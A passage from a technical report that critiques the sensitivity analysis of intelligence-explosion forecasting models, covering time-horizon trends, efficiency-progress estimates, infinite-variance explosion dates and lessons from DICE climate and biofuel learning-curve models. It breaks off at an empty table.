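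A better reason to doubt the capability condition is that Tadepalli assumes the horizon has the same meaning throughout its growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes, so part of the growth since 2023 came from this easier range. Extrapolating the same rate to longer tasks could overstate future progress.

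The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for its agents that range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The tasks may also differ in length, but the gap suggests that length isn't the only thing that matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's more recent tests, which include research tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to do such tasks however long the horizon gets, the human share of research stops shrinking, and k·s·g_h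 no longer measures automation.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's real research tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, grow much more slowly than METR's trend. Growth is faster at lower success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. This suggests that the horizon at that success level more than doubled in seven months, which implies a growth rate of at least 1.2 a year if the mix of tasks stayed similar. Tadepalli relies on METR's finding that the growth rate is the same at 50% and 80% success. If Naam's reading is right, that finding doesn't apply to work inside AI companies.

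An explosion is prevented if horizon growth is slow enough to bring r_C below 1. With the other inputs at the baseline, this happens when g_h is under 0.56, which means a doubling time longer than about 15 months. With the other inputs at their medians, the threshold is about 1.0, or a doubling time of about eight months. The slower readings of the evidence are not far from this second threshold.

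The estimate of k is also weak because it comes from 15 tasks of between four and 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at two hours instead of four lowers k to 0.73, and starting at one hour lowers it to 0.52. A single value of k should fit from any starting point in the tail, so the steady rise in k as the starting point moves up suggests that the assumed shape is wrong for at least part of this range. The model also applies k to research projects that take months, much longer than any task in the sample.

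### Four estimates of efficiency progress

The parameter g_ν has the largest Sobol index, so its range affects the results more than any other range does. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which measures how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls. Prices fall about 5- to 10-fold a year, and after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between providers, the paper attributes about a threefold gain to better algorithms. Tadepalli uses its figure for one test of graduate-level science questions, 3.22-fold a year.

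The other half is split equally among three studies of training. They don't measure the model's ν, the efficiency of running AI, but they cover a decade instead of a year and a half. The last column of the table approximates what the explosion share would be if g_ν came from each source alone, with that source's margin of error.

| Source of g_ν | Weight | g_ν | r_E | Explosion share, calculated |
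|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running language models | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 64% |
| Computing power to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 58% |
| Computing power to train image classifiers | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 48% |
| Training innovations that help equally at every scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0% |

The last source, which gives 0.09, is based on retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. It attributes most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to changes that work better in larger training runs, and only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years to the rest. The scenario holds hardware fixed, so gains that depended on ever larger training runs might not continue. The estimate could therefore be closer to the relevant quantity than its small weight implies.

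Tadepalli averages the four rates to get 0.92 and averages their margins of error to get the spread. The spread therefore reflects the uncertainty within each estimate but not the differences between them. The resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes the lowest estimate.

One could instead pick one source at random for each draw, with the same weights, and then draw g_ν from that source's own distribution, which preserves the disagreement between sources. The share of explosions barely changes, at about 50%, but the first-order index of g_ν rises from 0.45 to about 0.52. So the published index probably understates how much of the model's uncertainty comes from efficiency progress.

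The centre of the distribution is less robust than its spread. Averaging the logarithms of the four rates, a natural choice for growth rates that differ by a factor of ten, lowers the centre from 0.92 to 0.71 and r_E to 0.83. Leaving out the lowest source raises the centre to 1.08 and r_E to 1.26. The baseline finding that efficiency narrowly clears its threshold therefore depends on how the rates are averaged.

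### The independence of the inputs

Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because, he writes, they come from unrelated data sources. This isn't quite true, since the study of language-model training that contributes to g_ν also serves as a check on s, and METR's task suite supplies both k and g_h. But sharing a source is neither necessary nor sufficient for two inputs to depend on each other.

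A likelier dependence is between g_ν and s. Both measure how fast software is improving. If algorithms progress faster than the central estimates suggest, efficiency grows faster and software also accounts for more of the growth in the horizon. The two conditions would then tend to hold together. Even a perfect rank correlation between g_ν and s would raise the share of explosions only from 49% to about 53%, so independence is a tolerable assumption here. (This too is an approximate calculation.)

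The link between g_ν and g_R is more serious. The returns to research are supposed to measure how one responds to the other, so both rates need to come from the same period. The data on research staff growth come mostly from the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the training studies begin in 2012. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, the denominator used with the training studies is too large, and the true returns were higher. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch, but the Monte Carlo simulation can't correct it, because drawing the two rates at random doesn't match them by period.

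Another weakness of the g_R range is that no data support its lower end, 0.64. Tadepalli sets it at the same proportional distance below the baseline as the upper end, 1.15, is above it. The upper end comes from counting computing power for experiments as a research input.

### Computing power for experiments

Apart from this upper end, the analysis leaves out computing power for experiments. All the computing power in the model runs automated researchers. Tadepalli calls the omission critical and describes his model as a theory of how AI labour contributes to an explosion, without a full account of the role of computing power.

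A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Ho and Whitfill's Cobb-Douglas correction gives labour a weight of one third, and the upper end of g_R comes from the same weights. With both, the efficiency returns fall to

r_E = ⅓ × 0.92 / 1.15 ≈ 0.27.

Efficiency would have to grow at about 3.5 a year, more than thirtyfold, to reach the threshold. Almost none of Tadepalli's draws come close.

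The ranking changes when we add a switch between the two versions of the model, as in the earlier treatment of compute bottlenecks. If each version has a probability of one half, explosions occur in about 25% of the draws. The first-order index of g_ν falls from 0.45 to 0.15, while the switch has an index of 0.32. Efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to learn about within the published model, but for someone who thinks a strict compute bottleneck is as likely as not, the first priority would be to find out whether it exists.

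### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, from distributions Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is "not the probability" of an explosion, and adds that data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model were right. In his conclusion, he is less careful and calls the same figure the "likelihood of being in an SIE".

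The warning is sound, and the preceding tests quantify it. The share ranges from 0% to 64% depending on the source of efficiency estimates, and assigning a 50% probability to a strict compute bottleneck halves it. The simulation does establish that plausible input values lie on both sides of the threshold, which supports Tadepalli's modest claim that an explosion is plausible but uncertain.

The same warning applies to the 45%. It comes from the same draws, so it can't measure how much of our real uncertainty is due to efficiency progress. Including the sources' disagreement raises it, and including uncertainty about the equation lowers it.

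One of Tadepalli's policy suggestions relies more heavily on the central estimate. He proposes that a government that wants to prevent an explosion could cap efficiency progress. He calculates that at the baseline, the cap would have to lower the efficiency returns by only about 6%. At 2.52, the top of the 95% interval, it would have to lower them by 60%, and at the bottom of the interval no cap would be needed. The direction of the advice follows from the model, since both conditions are necessary, but the 6% figure is far too precise to plan with.

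### Should efficiency progress be measured first?

Within the model, efficiency progress is a strong candidate for measurement because it has the highest first-order and total-order indices and the evidence about it is poor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which models access to AI on small budgets, also treats the extent of algorithmic progress in running language models as an open question.

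But measuring g_ν alone would capture only part of its value, because the efficiency condition depends on the ratio of g_ν to g_R. Learning g_ν removes 45% of the variance and learning g_R removes 11%, while learning both removes about 77%, calculated from Tadepalli's distributions. The extra 21 percentage points come from the interaction between them. The advice should therefore be to measure efficiency and research input together, for the same organisations and over the same period. Tadepalli suggests something similar when he asks for data on how efficiency responds to research effort, but his main recommendation mentions only efficiency.

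The ranking would also change as the data improved. If better measurements halved the spread of g_ν on a logarithmic scale, its first-order index would fall to roughly a quarter, and the index for research-input growth would be about as high. It therefore makes sense to measure efficiency first, but not to spend the whole measurement budget on it.

Tadepalli measures research input by the number of researchers, assuming that AI did little of the research during the period he studies. That assumption is failing, which makes research input harder to count. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR considers the factor of two very uncertain, with a plausible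 range of 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

Suppose AI doubles a company's research input within a year and efficiency progress also doubles, from 0.92 to 1.84. An analyst who counts only staff would calculate an r_E of 1.84 / 0.86 = 2.1 and predict a strong explosion. Adding AI's contribution, ln 2 = 0.69, to the denominator lowers r_E to 1.2. A better estimate of efficiency progress would therefore make the forecast worse if the estimate of research input still left out AI.

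OpenAI has released data on how the perplexity of its pretraining, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has improved over time, and has urged other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. These data track progress in training, which Tadepalli uses as a proxy for the quantity he needs. Measuring that quantity directly would mean recording how much computing power each new model needs to perform a fixed set of research tasks at a fixed standard of quality. OpenAI already reports success rates and spending on agents, but these aren't enough, because a higher success rate can come from using more computing power as well as from using it more efficiently.

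## Explosion dates: when the variance is not defined

Some input values put the explosion centuries away and others rule it out. The Sobol indices of the explosion date therefore depend on how long the analyst runs the simulation, which has nothing to do with AI. Tadepalli's yes-or-no output avoids this problem.

### How the cut-off sets the variance

Suppose the growth rate of AI technology is g = g₀·A^m, starting from A = 1. In the idea-production equation, the exponent m is λ − β. (It is unrelated to the m for research taste in the AI Futures Model.) If m is above zero, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite after

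t = 1 / (m·g₀)

years. If m is zero or negative, that never happens.

Let g₀ be 1 per year and m be uniform between 0 and 0.5. The earliest possible explosion date is 2 years and the median is 4. The probability that the explosion takes longer than t years is 2/t, which shrinks slowly as t grows. A simulation has to stop at some year, and here the analyst records that year as the explosion date for any run that has not exploded by then. The results below, like all others for this example, are illustrative calculations.

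| Cut-off | Runs that reach it | Mean date | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 5.2 years | 9 |
| 100 years | 2% | 9.8 years | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 14.4 years | 3,800 |

Each tenfold extension of the cut-off adds 4.6 years to the mean, and without a cut-off both the mean and the variance are infinite. Sobol′'s decomposition requires a square-integrable output, meaning one whose square has a finite average (Borgonovo 2012, *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*), so it doesn't cover this case.

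Calculating 1/m directly instead of simulating doesn't help. In 1,000 random draws, the longest time to explosion is typically about 2,900 years, and in 100,000 draws it is about 290,000 years. One or two runs can therefore dominate the estimated variance, and a new sample may give a very different estimate.

The cut-off also changes the apparent importance of other inputs. If g₀ also varies, log-uniformly between 0.5 and 2, its first-order index is 0.17 with a cut-off of 10 years, 0.03 with 100 years and 0.007 with 1,000 years. An analyst who used the 1,000-year cut-off might stop studying g₀, although halving it doubles the time to every explosion.

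A cut-off is legitimate if it matches how the dates will be used. For example, a planner who treats all dates after 2100 alike can use "the date or 2100, whichever comes first" as the output. The sensitivity indices are then well defined, but they apply to the capped date, so the author has to report the cut-off with them.

### Random improvements and uncertain returns

The example has no randomness once the inputs are known. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version in which improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor, and improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^m. They prove that an explosion is certain if m is positive and impossible otherwise, as in the version without randomness, but its date is now random.

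For an illustration they use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, which give m = 0.39, and an initial growth rate equivalent to the same 4.5-month doubling time. Without randomness, the explosion comes after 16.65 months. With it, the spread depends on the size of the improvements:

| Size of each improvement | Mean date | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
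| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

Random variation averages out over many small improvements but not over a few large ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that improvement size does not correspond directly to any empirical quantity. An analyst who adds it to a takeoff model therefore adds another poorly known input, along with variance that would remain even if every input were known.

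If m is known and positive, this randomness leaves the mean and variance finite, because very late dates are exponentially unlikely. Uncertainty about m can make both infinite. Li and colleagues prove that if the probability density of m is positive and continuous at zero, the chance that an explosion takes longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average waiting time is then infinite, even among cases where an explosion is certain eventually. The uniform example follows the same rule, with a probability of 2/t.

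They also work through an example using one of Chan and colleagues' 90% intervals for r, about 0.73 to 2.09. A log-normal distribution fitted to this interval gives r a 74% chance of exceeding 1. When r exceeds 1, the median time to explosion is 17.3 months, but 15% of cases take longer than five years and 7.4% take longer than ten. Doubling the waiting time roughly halves the probability of exceeding it. If the mean were calculated only up to a cut-off time, each tenfold extension of the cut-off would add about 20 months (calculated from their published constant). They stress that these numbers illustrate the theorem and do not forecast AI development.

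The theorem applies only if the distribution of m reaches zero. If an analyst had strong evidence that m is at least 0.1, no date in the example could exceed 10 years and the variance would be finite. There is no such evidence for the returns to software research, because the published intervals include values on both sides of the threshold.

### Feedback loops that take time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), questions whether there is a date to analyse at all. For any equation in which the speed of progress depends on the current level, dA/dt = f(A), the explosion date is the total time needed for all the successive gains in A:

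t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

Growth can accelerate forever while this total is infinite. If f(A) = A log A, for example, the growth rate keeps rising but A stays finite at every date. In the power law used above, acceleration and an explosion date always occur together, but that is a property of the formula. A sensitivity analysis that varies only m keeps this formula, and so assumes that the two always occur together.

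Ord then drops the assumption that feedback is continuous. Each AI system helps to build the next, and he calls the time each loop takes the generation time. For A to become infinite by a finite date, two things must both happen. A must grow without bound over the loops, and the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The second condition has the same sort of sharp edge as m = 0. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^p years. If p = 1 the sum is infinite. For p slightly above 1 the sum is finite but enormous, and it falls quickly as p increases:

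| p | Total time for all loops |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 101 years |
| 1.1 | 10.6 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years |

These sums are calculated from Ord's condition. An uncertain p whose distribution reaches 1 would therefore give the date an infinite mean, as an uncertain m does. Ord calls such feedback loops "exquisitely sensitive to fine differences near the borderlines of their behaviours" and points out that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

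He considers it very unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. In his simplest example, which comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, with an explosion after four years. If no doubling can take less than a day, the explosion never happens. Yet the first ten doublings are identical in the two versions, and they end only a day and a half before the four years are up. (The comparison with a one-day floor is an added calculation.) The minimum generation time would therefore determine the result of an analysis of the explosion date, but it would hardly affect what anyone observed in those four years.

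Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different equation. If each improvement in research takes a fixed time to deploy, A never becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, A still grows extremely fast, its logarithm doubling about every six months. An analyst who reported only explosion dates would record "never" both for this run and for one in which progress fizzled out.

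### Sweeps near the threshold

One-at-a-time sweeps don't use variance, but their results are also unstable near m = 0. With a baseline of m = 0.25 and g₀ = 1, the explosion date is 4 years. Raising m to 0.5 shortens this to 2 years, while lowering it to 0.05 gives 20 years and lowering it to 0.01 gives 100. At m = 0 there is no explosion. The length of m's bar in a tornado plot therefore depends mostly on how close the low value is to zero.

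The bar for g₀ depends on the baseline value of m. Moving g₀ from 0.5 to 2 shortens the wait from 8 years to 2 if m is 0.25, but from 200 years to 50 if m is 0.01. If the baseline m is zero or negative, g₀ appears to have no effect.

Morris screening has the same problem. A four-level grid from 0 to 0.5 includes m = 0, where the explosion date is "never", so half of the steps in m start or end there and have no finite elementary effect. Raising the lowest level to 0.001 would let the program run, but μ* would depend on that choice.

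### Changing the output

The simplest remedy is to choose an output with a finite variance. The next table gives the first-order indices of m and g₀ for several choices, with m uniform between 0 and 0.5 and g₀ between 0.5 and 2 as before.

| Output | Index of m | Index of g₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Date, cut off at 10 years | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Date, cut off at 1,000 years | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| Explosion before year 4, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.18 |
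| Explosion before year 100, yes or no | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Logarithm of the date | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Rank of the date | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Time until A has grown 1,000-fold | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Time until A has grown 1,000,000-fold | 0.63 | 0.27 |

A yes-or-no output, such as whether the explosion happens before a deadline, has a defined variance even if some runs never explode. However, it ignores differences between dates on the same side of the deadline, and the sensitivity indices depend on which deadline is chosen. A policymaker who needs five years to prepare has a reason to choose year 5, but an author without such a reason should report results for several deadlines.

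Taking the logarithm of the explosion date removes the interaction between m and g₀, as it does for Davidson's gap and growth rate, and makes the variance finite. But the indices then describe proportional changes, so moving the date from 2 years to 4 counts as much as moving it from 200 to 400. The logarithm also fails if some runs never explode. Suppose m's range extends down to −0.25, so that a third of the runs have no date, and those runs are recorded at the cut-off. With g₀ fixed at 1, the variance of the logarithm is 0.4 at a cut-off of 10 years, 2.5 at 100 and 6.7 at 1,000, and it keeps growing as the cut-off increases.

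The analyst can handle these cases by ranking the runs from earliest to latest, with runs that never explode tied for last place. Ranking discards the distances between dates, so two neighbouring runs that explode in years 40 and 400 differ by one place. It can also create interactions that the original formula doesn't have, although in this example they account for only about 4% of the variance.

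Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, found that transforming an output can make estimates converge when they otherwise would not. They warn that conclusions about the original output may be misleading if the sensitivity measure changes with the transformation, as Sobol indices do.

Another option is to measure the time until A reaches a fixed level. Ord's formula for this is the same integral, stopped at that level. In the example, a thousandfold increase takes between 1.9 and 6.9 years at g₀ = 1. The time is finite even if m is zero, so the analyst needs no cut-off. The drawback is that the ranking of the parameters depends on the level, as the last two rows of the table show. For a thousandfold increase, g₀ is slightly more important than m, but for a millionfold increase m is clearly more important,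 because acceleration has longer to build up. The analyst therefore has to explain why the chosen level matters.

The milestone must be a level of technology, not a growth rate. The time for the growth rate to rise tenfold is 0.9 / (m·g₀) years. This is always 90% of the explosion date, so it grows without limit too.

### Comparing whole distributions

Borgonovo's delta doesn't use variance at all. The analyst compares the distribution of the output when all inputs vary with its distribution when one input has a known value. If f is the first probability density and f_x the second,

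delta = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f_x(y)| dy.

The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta is 0 if the output is independent of the input, and 1 for all the inputs together. In the example, delta is 0.54 for m and 0.28 for g₀. Calculating these values requires no cut-off, and they are the same for the date, its logarithm and its rank.

Delta can also detect effects that a first-order index misses. In the earlier model y = (r − 1) · a, the first-order index of a is 0 but delta is 0.40 (again a calculation), because learning a changes how widely y can vary. Delta remains well defined when inputs are correlated, as they are in the AI Futures Model.

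The original definition needs a smooth density, which a model with a "never" outcome doesn't have. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) defines the measure more generally, as the distance between the joint distribution of an input and the output and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. This definition covers discrete outputs, such as yes or no, and an analyst could treat "never" as one more possible value.

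PAWN, which Pianosi and Wagener introduced in 2015, uses cumulative distributions instead of densities, which are harder to estimate from a limited number of runs. For each value of an input, the analyst finds the largest vertical gap between the output's cumulative curve with that input fixed and its curve with all inputs varying, then summarises the gaps, for example by their mean or median. In the example, the average gap is 0.46 for m and 0.26 for g₀. According to the documentation of SAFE Toolbox, a software package for sensitivity analysis, PAWN can also focus on part of the output's range, such as its extreme values. For takeoff, that could be the earliest dates.

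Neither measure divides the variance into separate effects and interactions. The delta values for m and g₀ add up to 0.82, but the remaining 0.18 is not the share due to interactions. Like Sobol indices, neither measure shows the direction of an input's effect. PAWN also requires the analyst to choose how many intervals to divide each input into and how to summarise the gaps. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) reports that these choices can change the ranking of inputs, and that PAWN may fail to distinguish an influential input that acts through interactions from one with no influence.

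These measures can rank inputs differently from Sobol indices even when the variance is finite. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) includes a model of bearing lifetimes whose output is highly skewed. Its two main inputs have first-order Sobol indices of 0.47 and 0.39 but delta values of 0.23 and 0.27, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

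The alternatives to the Sobol index do not always agree with each other. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), the Sobol index ranks wind speed far above humidity, because fixing the wind speed removes the long tail of the output. Delta ranks wind speed only moderately above humidity, and PAWN ranks humidity first. An analyst who cares about the tail may find the Sobol ranking more useful, provided the variance exists. The analyst could instead measure how each input affects a chosen percentile of the output, as *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) proposes. Percentiles are finite even when the mean is not, unless so many runs never explode that the chosen percentile falls among them.

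### Takeoff outputs exposed to the problem

None of the takeoff analyses described so far reports Sobol indices for a date. Several of their outputs would cause trouble if someone calculated such indices:

- **The 17 months in which growth rises tenfold, from Chan and colleagues.** This is a growth-rate milestone, so it recedes without limit as λ approaches β.
- **The singularity within six years in the innovation-network model.** The date would have the same long tail if the strength of the feedback loops were uncertain around the threshold.
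- **The year of full automation in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.** The 11% of runs that had not reached it by 2100 would make the variance depend on where the simulation stops.
- **The date at which the time horizon becomes infinite in superexponential forecasts.** In the simple formula this is T / (1 − g), which grows without limit as g approaches 1.

The arrival date of an automated coder is less exposed to this problem than the last of these, because the required horizon is finite and an exponential trend also reaches it. Medians and probabilities within a fixed period avoid the problem, and the AI Futures Project and Davidson mostly report those. Davidson and Houlden's probability of compressing three years of progress into one also describes a yes-or-no outcome.

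*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), which is not one of these analyses, simulates self-improving AI with random shocks and cuts each run off after 200 periods. The singularity arrives in period 25 without the shocks, but with them it arrives anywhere between periods 25 and 200, and in some runs not before the cut-off. The average date and its variance would depend on how the analyst treated those unfinished runs, but the share of runs that explode by period 50 or 100 would not.

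## Global analyses of other feedback models: climate economics and biofuels

No one appears to have published both a one-at-a-time sweep and a global sensitivity analysis of the same takeoff model. Tadepalli calculated Sobol indices but published no sweep. Davidson published a sweep and a Monte Carlo simulation but did not calculate how much each input contributed to the spread of the results. By the standard of *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models of investment under uncertainty, such a simulation isn't strictly a global sensitivity analysis, but adding a simulation to a sweep is better than using the sweep alone.

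In economist William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), production causes emissions, which warm the climate, and warming reduces later production. A planner with perfect foresight chooses investment and emission cuts to maximise the well-being of present and future generations. The GATE model has a similar planner, and the paper *GATE* classes the model as an integrated assessment model, the same family as DICE.

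### Nordhaus's sweep of eight inputs

In a 2008 book, Nordhaus analysed eight of the 51 inputs to the 2007 version of DICE, choosing them from earlier DICE studies and other scholars' work. In *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) reproduce his sweep and compare it with a global analysis.

Nordhaus moved each input between one and six standard deviations from its mean while holding the others fixed. One of his outputs was the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more ton, which was $28.10 in the baseline run. The second column below shows how much this cost rose when each input moved one standard deviation. The last two columns show where the same inputs rank in Anderson and colleagues' later analysis of all 51 inputs.

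| Input | Change in social cost of carbon, sweep | Rank among 51, social cost of carbon | Rank among 51, emissions in 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage coefficient | +46% | 5 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity (warming from doubled CO2) | +35% | 3 | 7 |
| Productivity growth | +28% | 11 | 3 |
| Population limit | +14% | 12 | 8 |
| Carbon-cycle coefficient | +4% | 13 | 21 |
| Change in carbon intensity | +1% | 36 | 6 |
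| Cost of the backstop technology | 0% | 32 | 12 |
| Fossil fuel limit | 0% | 26 | 34 |

(The percentages are calculated from the published dollar values.)

The ranking of the inputs depends partly on the step size. Climate sensitivity ranks second at one standard deviation, third at two, and second again from three onwards. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the sweep fails to identify the key inputs. That seems too harsh for this output, since the same three inputs rank highest at every step size and the damage coefficient is always first.

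For emissions, the step size matters more. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increases emissions in 2105 from 19 billion tons of carbon to 104 billion, but raising it by six increases them to only 25 billion. Someone who stopped the sweep at four would conclude that faster growth always means higher emissions.

### The same inputs in a global analysis

Anderson and colleagues first kept Nordhaus's eight inputs and his probability distributions, and calculated Borgonovo's delta from a Monte Carlo simulation. As in the sweep, the damage coefficient, climate sensitivity and productivity growth had the most influence on the social cost of carbon, and productivity growth had the most influence on emissions. Several other inputs mattered more for emissions than they had in the sweep.

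It also found large interactions. Interactions between pairs of inputs account for 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions. (Anderson and colleagues estimated these shares from a fitted approximation to DICE, so they include any error in the fit.)

The strongest interaction for the social cost of carbon is between productivity growth and the cost of the backstop, a technology that could replace all fossil fuels. In the sweep, changing the backstop's cost by six standard deviations moved the social cost of carbon by only one cent. An analyst who relied on the sweep would have held the backstop's cost constant and missed the interaction, as with the feedback strength a in y = (r − 1) · a.

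Emissions show the same pattern. Climate sensitivity changes them by only 3% at six standard deviations, but its interaction with the damage coefficient affects them more than any other interaction does.

### All 51 inputs

Anderson and colleagues then varied all 51 inputs by up to 10% either way, with uniform distributions, in 10,000 runs. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs studied. The elasticity of capital, which measures how strongly production responds to more capital, ranked first for the social cost of carbon, and the exponent in the damage formula ranked first for emissions. Three of Nordhaus's eight (the backstop's cost, the carbon-cycle coefficient and the fossil fuel limit) never reached the top ten.

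This is weaker evidence against Nordhaus's selection than it looks, because the ranges changed along with the list of inputs. Giving every input a 10% range assumes that the elasticity of capital, which economists can estimate from national accounts, is as uncertain as climate sensitivity. Ranges of 5% and 20% gave consistent results, but they also assume that every input is equally uncertain. The ranking therefore shows which inputs DICE responds to most strongly per percentage change, which may not be the ones that contribute most to our actual uncertainty.

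A one-at-a-time sweep of all 51 inputs over the same ranges would have taken 103 runs and might well have found the elasticity of capital too, so the new ranking doesn't show that sweeps fail. The elasticity is more likely missing from the 2008 analysis because Nordhaus had left it out beforehand.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that such omissions occur because modellers tend to accept statistically estimated inputs and test only the speculative ones, but both kinds turned out to be influential. A takeoff modeller could make the same mistake by varying the returns to research while fixing labour's share of research spending at a published estimate.

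The ranking of inputs also depends on the output. The rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer ranks first for well-being across generations but 19th for temperature. The ranking for the social cost of carbon has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for the 2015 carbon tax, but only 0.66 with the ranking for emissions.

Anderson and colleagues got their rankings from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample, so the number of runs did not grow with the number of inputs. The same method would work on the saved runs of Davidson's simulation. It would be more informative than the correlations his reviewer requested, which Anderson and colleagues consider unreliable when a model is nonlinear or its inputs interact.

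### Sobol indices under fixed climate policies

In DICE, as in GATE, an input's measured effect includes the planner's response to the change in that input. Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models using global sensitivity analysis*, removed this response by writing a simulation version of DICE that follows a fixed policy. They calculated Sobol indices for three policies.

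They first checked that their version reproduced Nordhaus's one-at-a-time ranking for temperature. They then applied Sobol's method both to the inputs Nordhaus had selected and to a longer list. This design separates the effect of changing the method from the effect of adding inputs, which Anderson and colleagues' 51-input analysis does not. They conclude that analysts can misclassify important inputs when experts narrow the list in advance, especially if the analysts then vary the remaining inputs one at a time.

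*Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (Reed, 2012), an earlier presentation of the work, gives sensitivity indices from more than eight million sampled combinations of 31 inputs. The output is the total cost of climate damage and emission cuts, discounted to the present. Each cell below gives the first-order index, then the total-order index. A dash means the slides do not label that input for that policy.

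| Input | Business as usual | CO2 limited to twice the pre-industrial level | Warming limited to 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage exponent | 11%, 59% | 10%, 34% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 8%, 46% | 13%, 38% | 9%, 18% |
| Savings rate | 6%, 38% | 21%, 44% | 34%, 48% |
| Initial productivity growth | 4%, 31% | – | – |
| Initial backstop price | – | – | 9%, 14% |

Under business as usual, the six labelled first-order indices add up to only 33%, so interactions probably account for more than half of the variance. Under the 2 °C policy, the savings rate supplies about half of all first-order effects, which puts their sum near 68% and leaves about a third for interactions. (These sums are calculated from the slides.)

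The damage formula helps explain the difference. Damage depends on a coefficient times warming raised to an exponent, normally 2. Raising the exponent to 3 doubles this term at 2 °C but multiplies it by six at 6 °C. The exponent therefore matters most when other inputs produce high warming, and a strict policy prevents much of that interaction. Similarly, a limit on computing power could change which inputs matter most in a takeoff model, so an analyst comparing policies should calculate the indices separately for each policy.

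The baseline can also be far from typical. For the policy that limits CO2 to twice the pre-industrial level, *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* (2014) gives a baseline cost of $1.2 trillion. More than 90% of the sampled combinations cost more, and the worst exceed $60 trillion. Butler and colleagues do not claim that their samples reflect how likely each combination is, so the 90% isn't a probability. But a sweep from this baseline would start from a case much cheaper than most of those sampled.

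Butler and colleagues also use their results to question DICE, because they think climate damage in the model responds too little to the climate and carbon-cycle inputs. A modeller can use a surprisingly low Sobol index in this way to find equations to re-examine.

### Learning curves in a new industry

In DICE, economic growth causes warming, which then slows growth. The Biomass Scenario Learning Model has a feedback loop closer to the one in takeoff models: production brings experience, experience lowers costs, and lower costs attract investment in more production. It simulates three competing biofuel technologies, A, B and C, as each moves through pilot, demonstration and commercial stages. A small lead can grow until one technology dominates the market.

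*Application of a variance-based sensitivity analysis method to the Biomass Scenario Learning Model* (Jadun, Vimmerstedt and colleagues, 2017) varies nine inputs, one for each technology at each stage. Each input is a progress ratio, the cost after a doubling of cumulative production divided by the cost before it. The range of 0.65 to 0.90 comes from the history of comparable industries. After ten doublings, costs fall to 1.3% of their original level with a ratio of 0.65, but only to 35% with a ratio of 0.90 (this report's calculation). The returns to software research compound in a similar way.

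The output is total biofuel production in 2030. Jadun and colleagues ran the model 40,000 times, with a base sample of 2,000, which also allowed them to estimate an index for each pair of inputs. They resampled the results 1,000 times to get 95% intervals:

| Progress ratio | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
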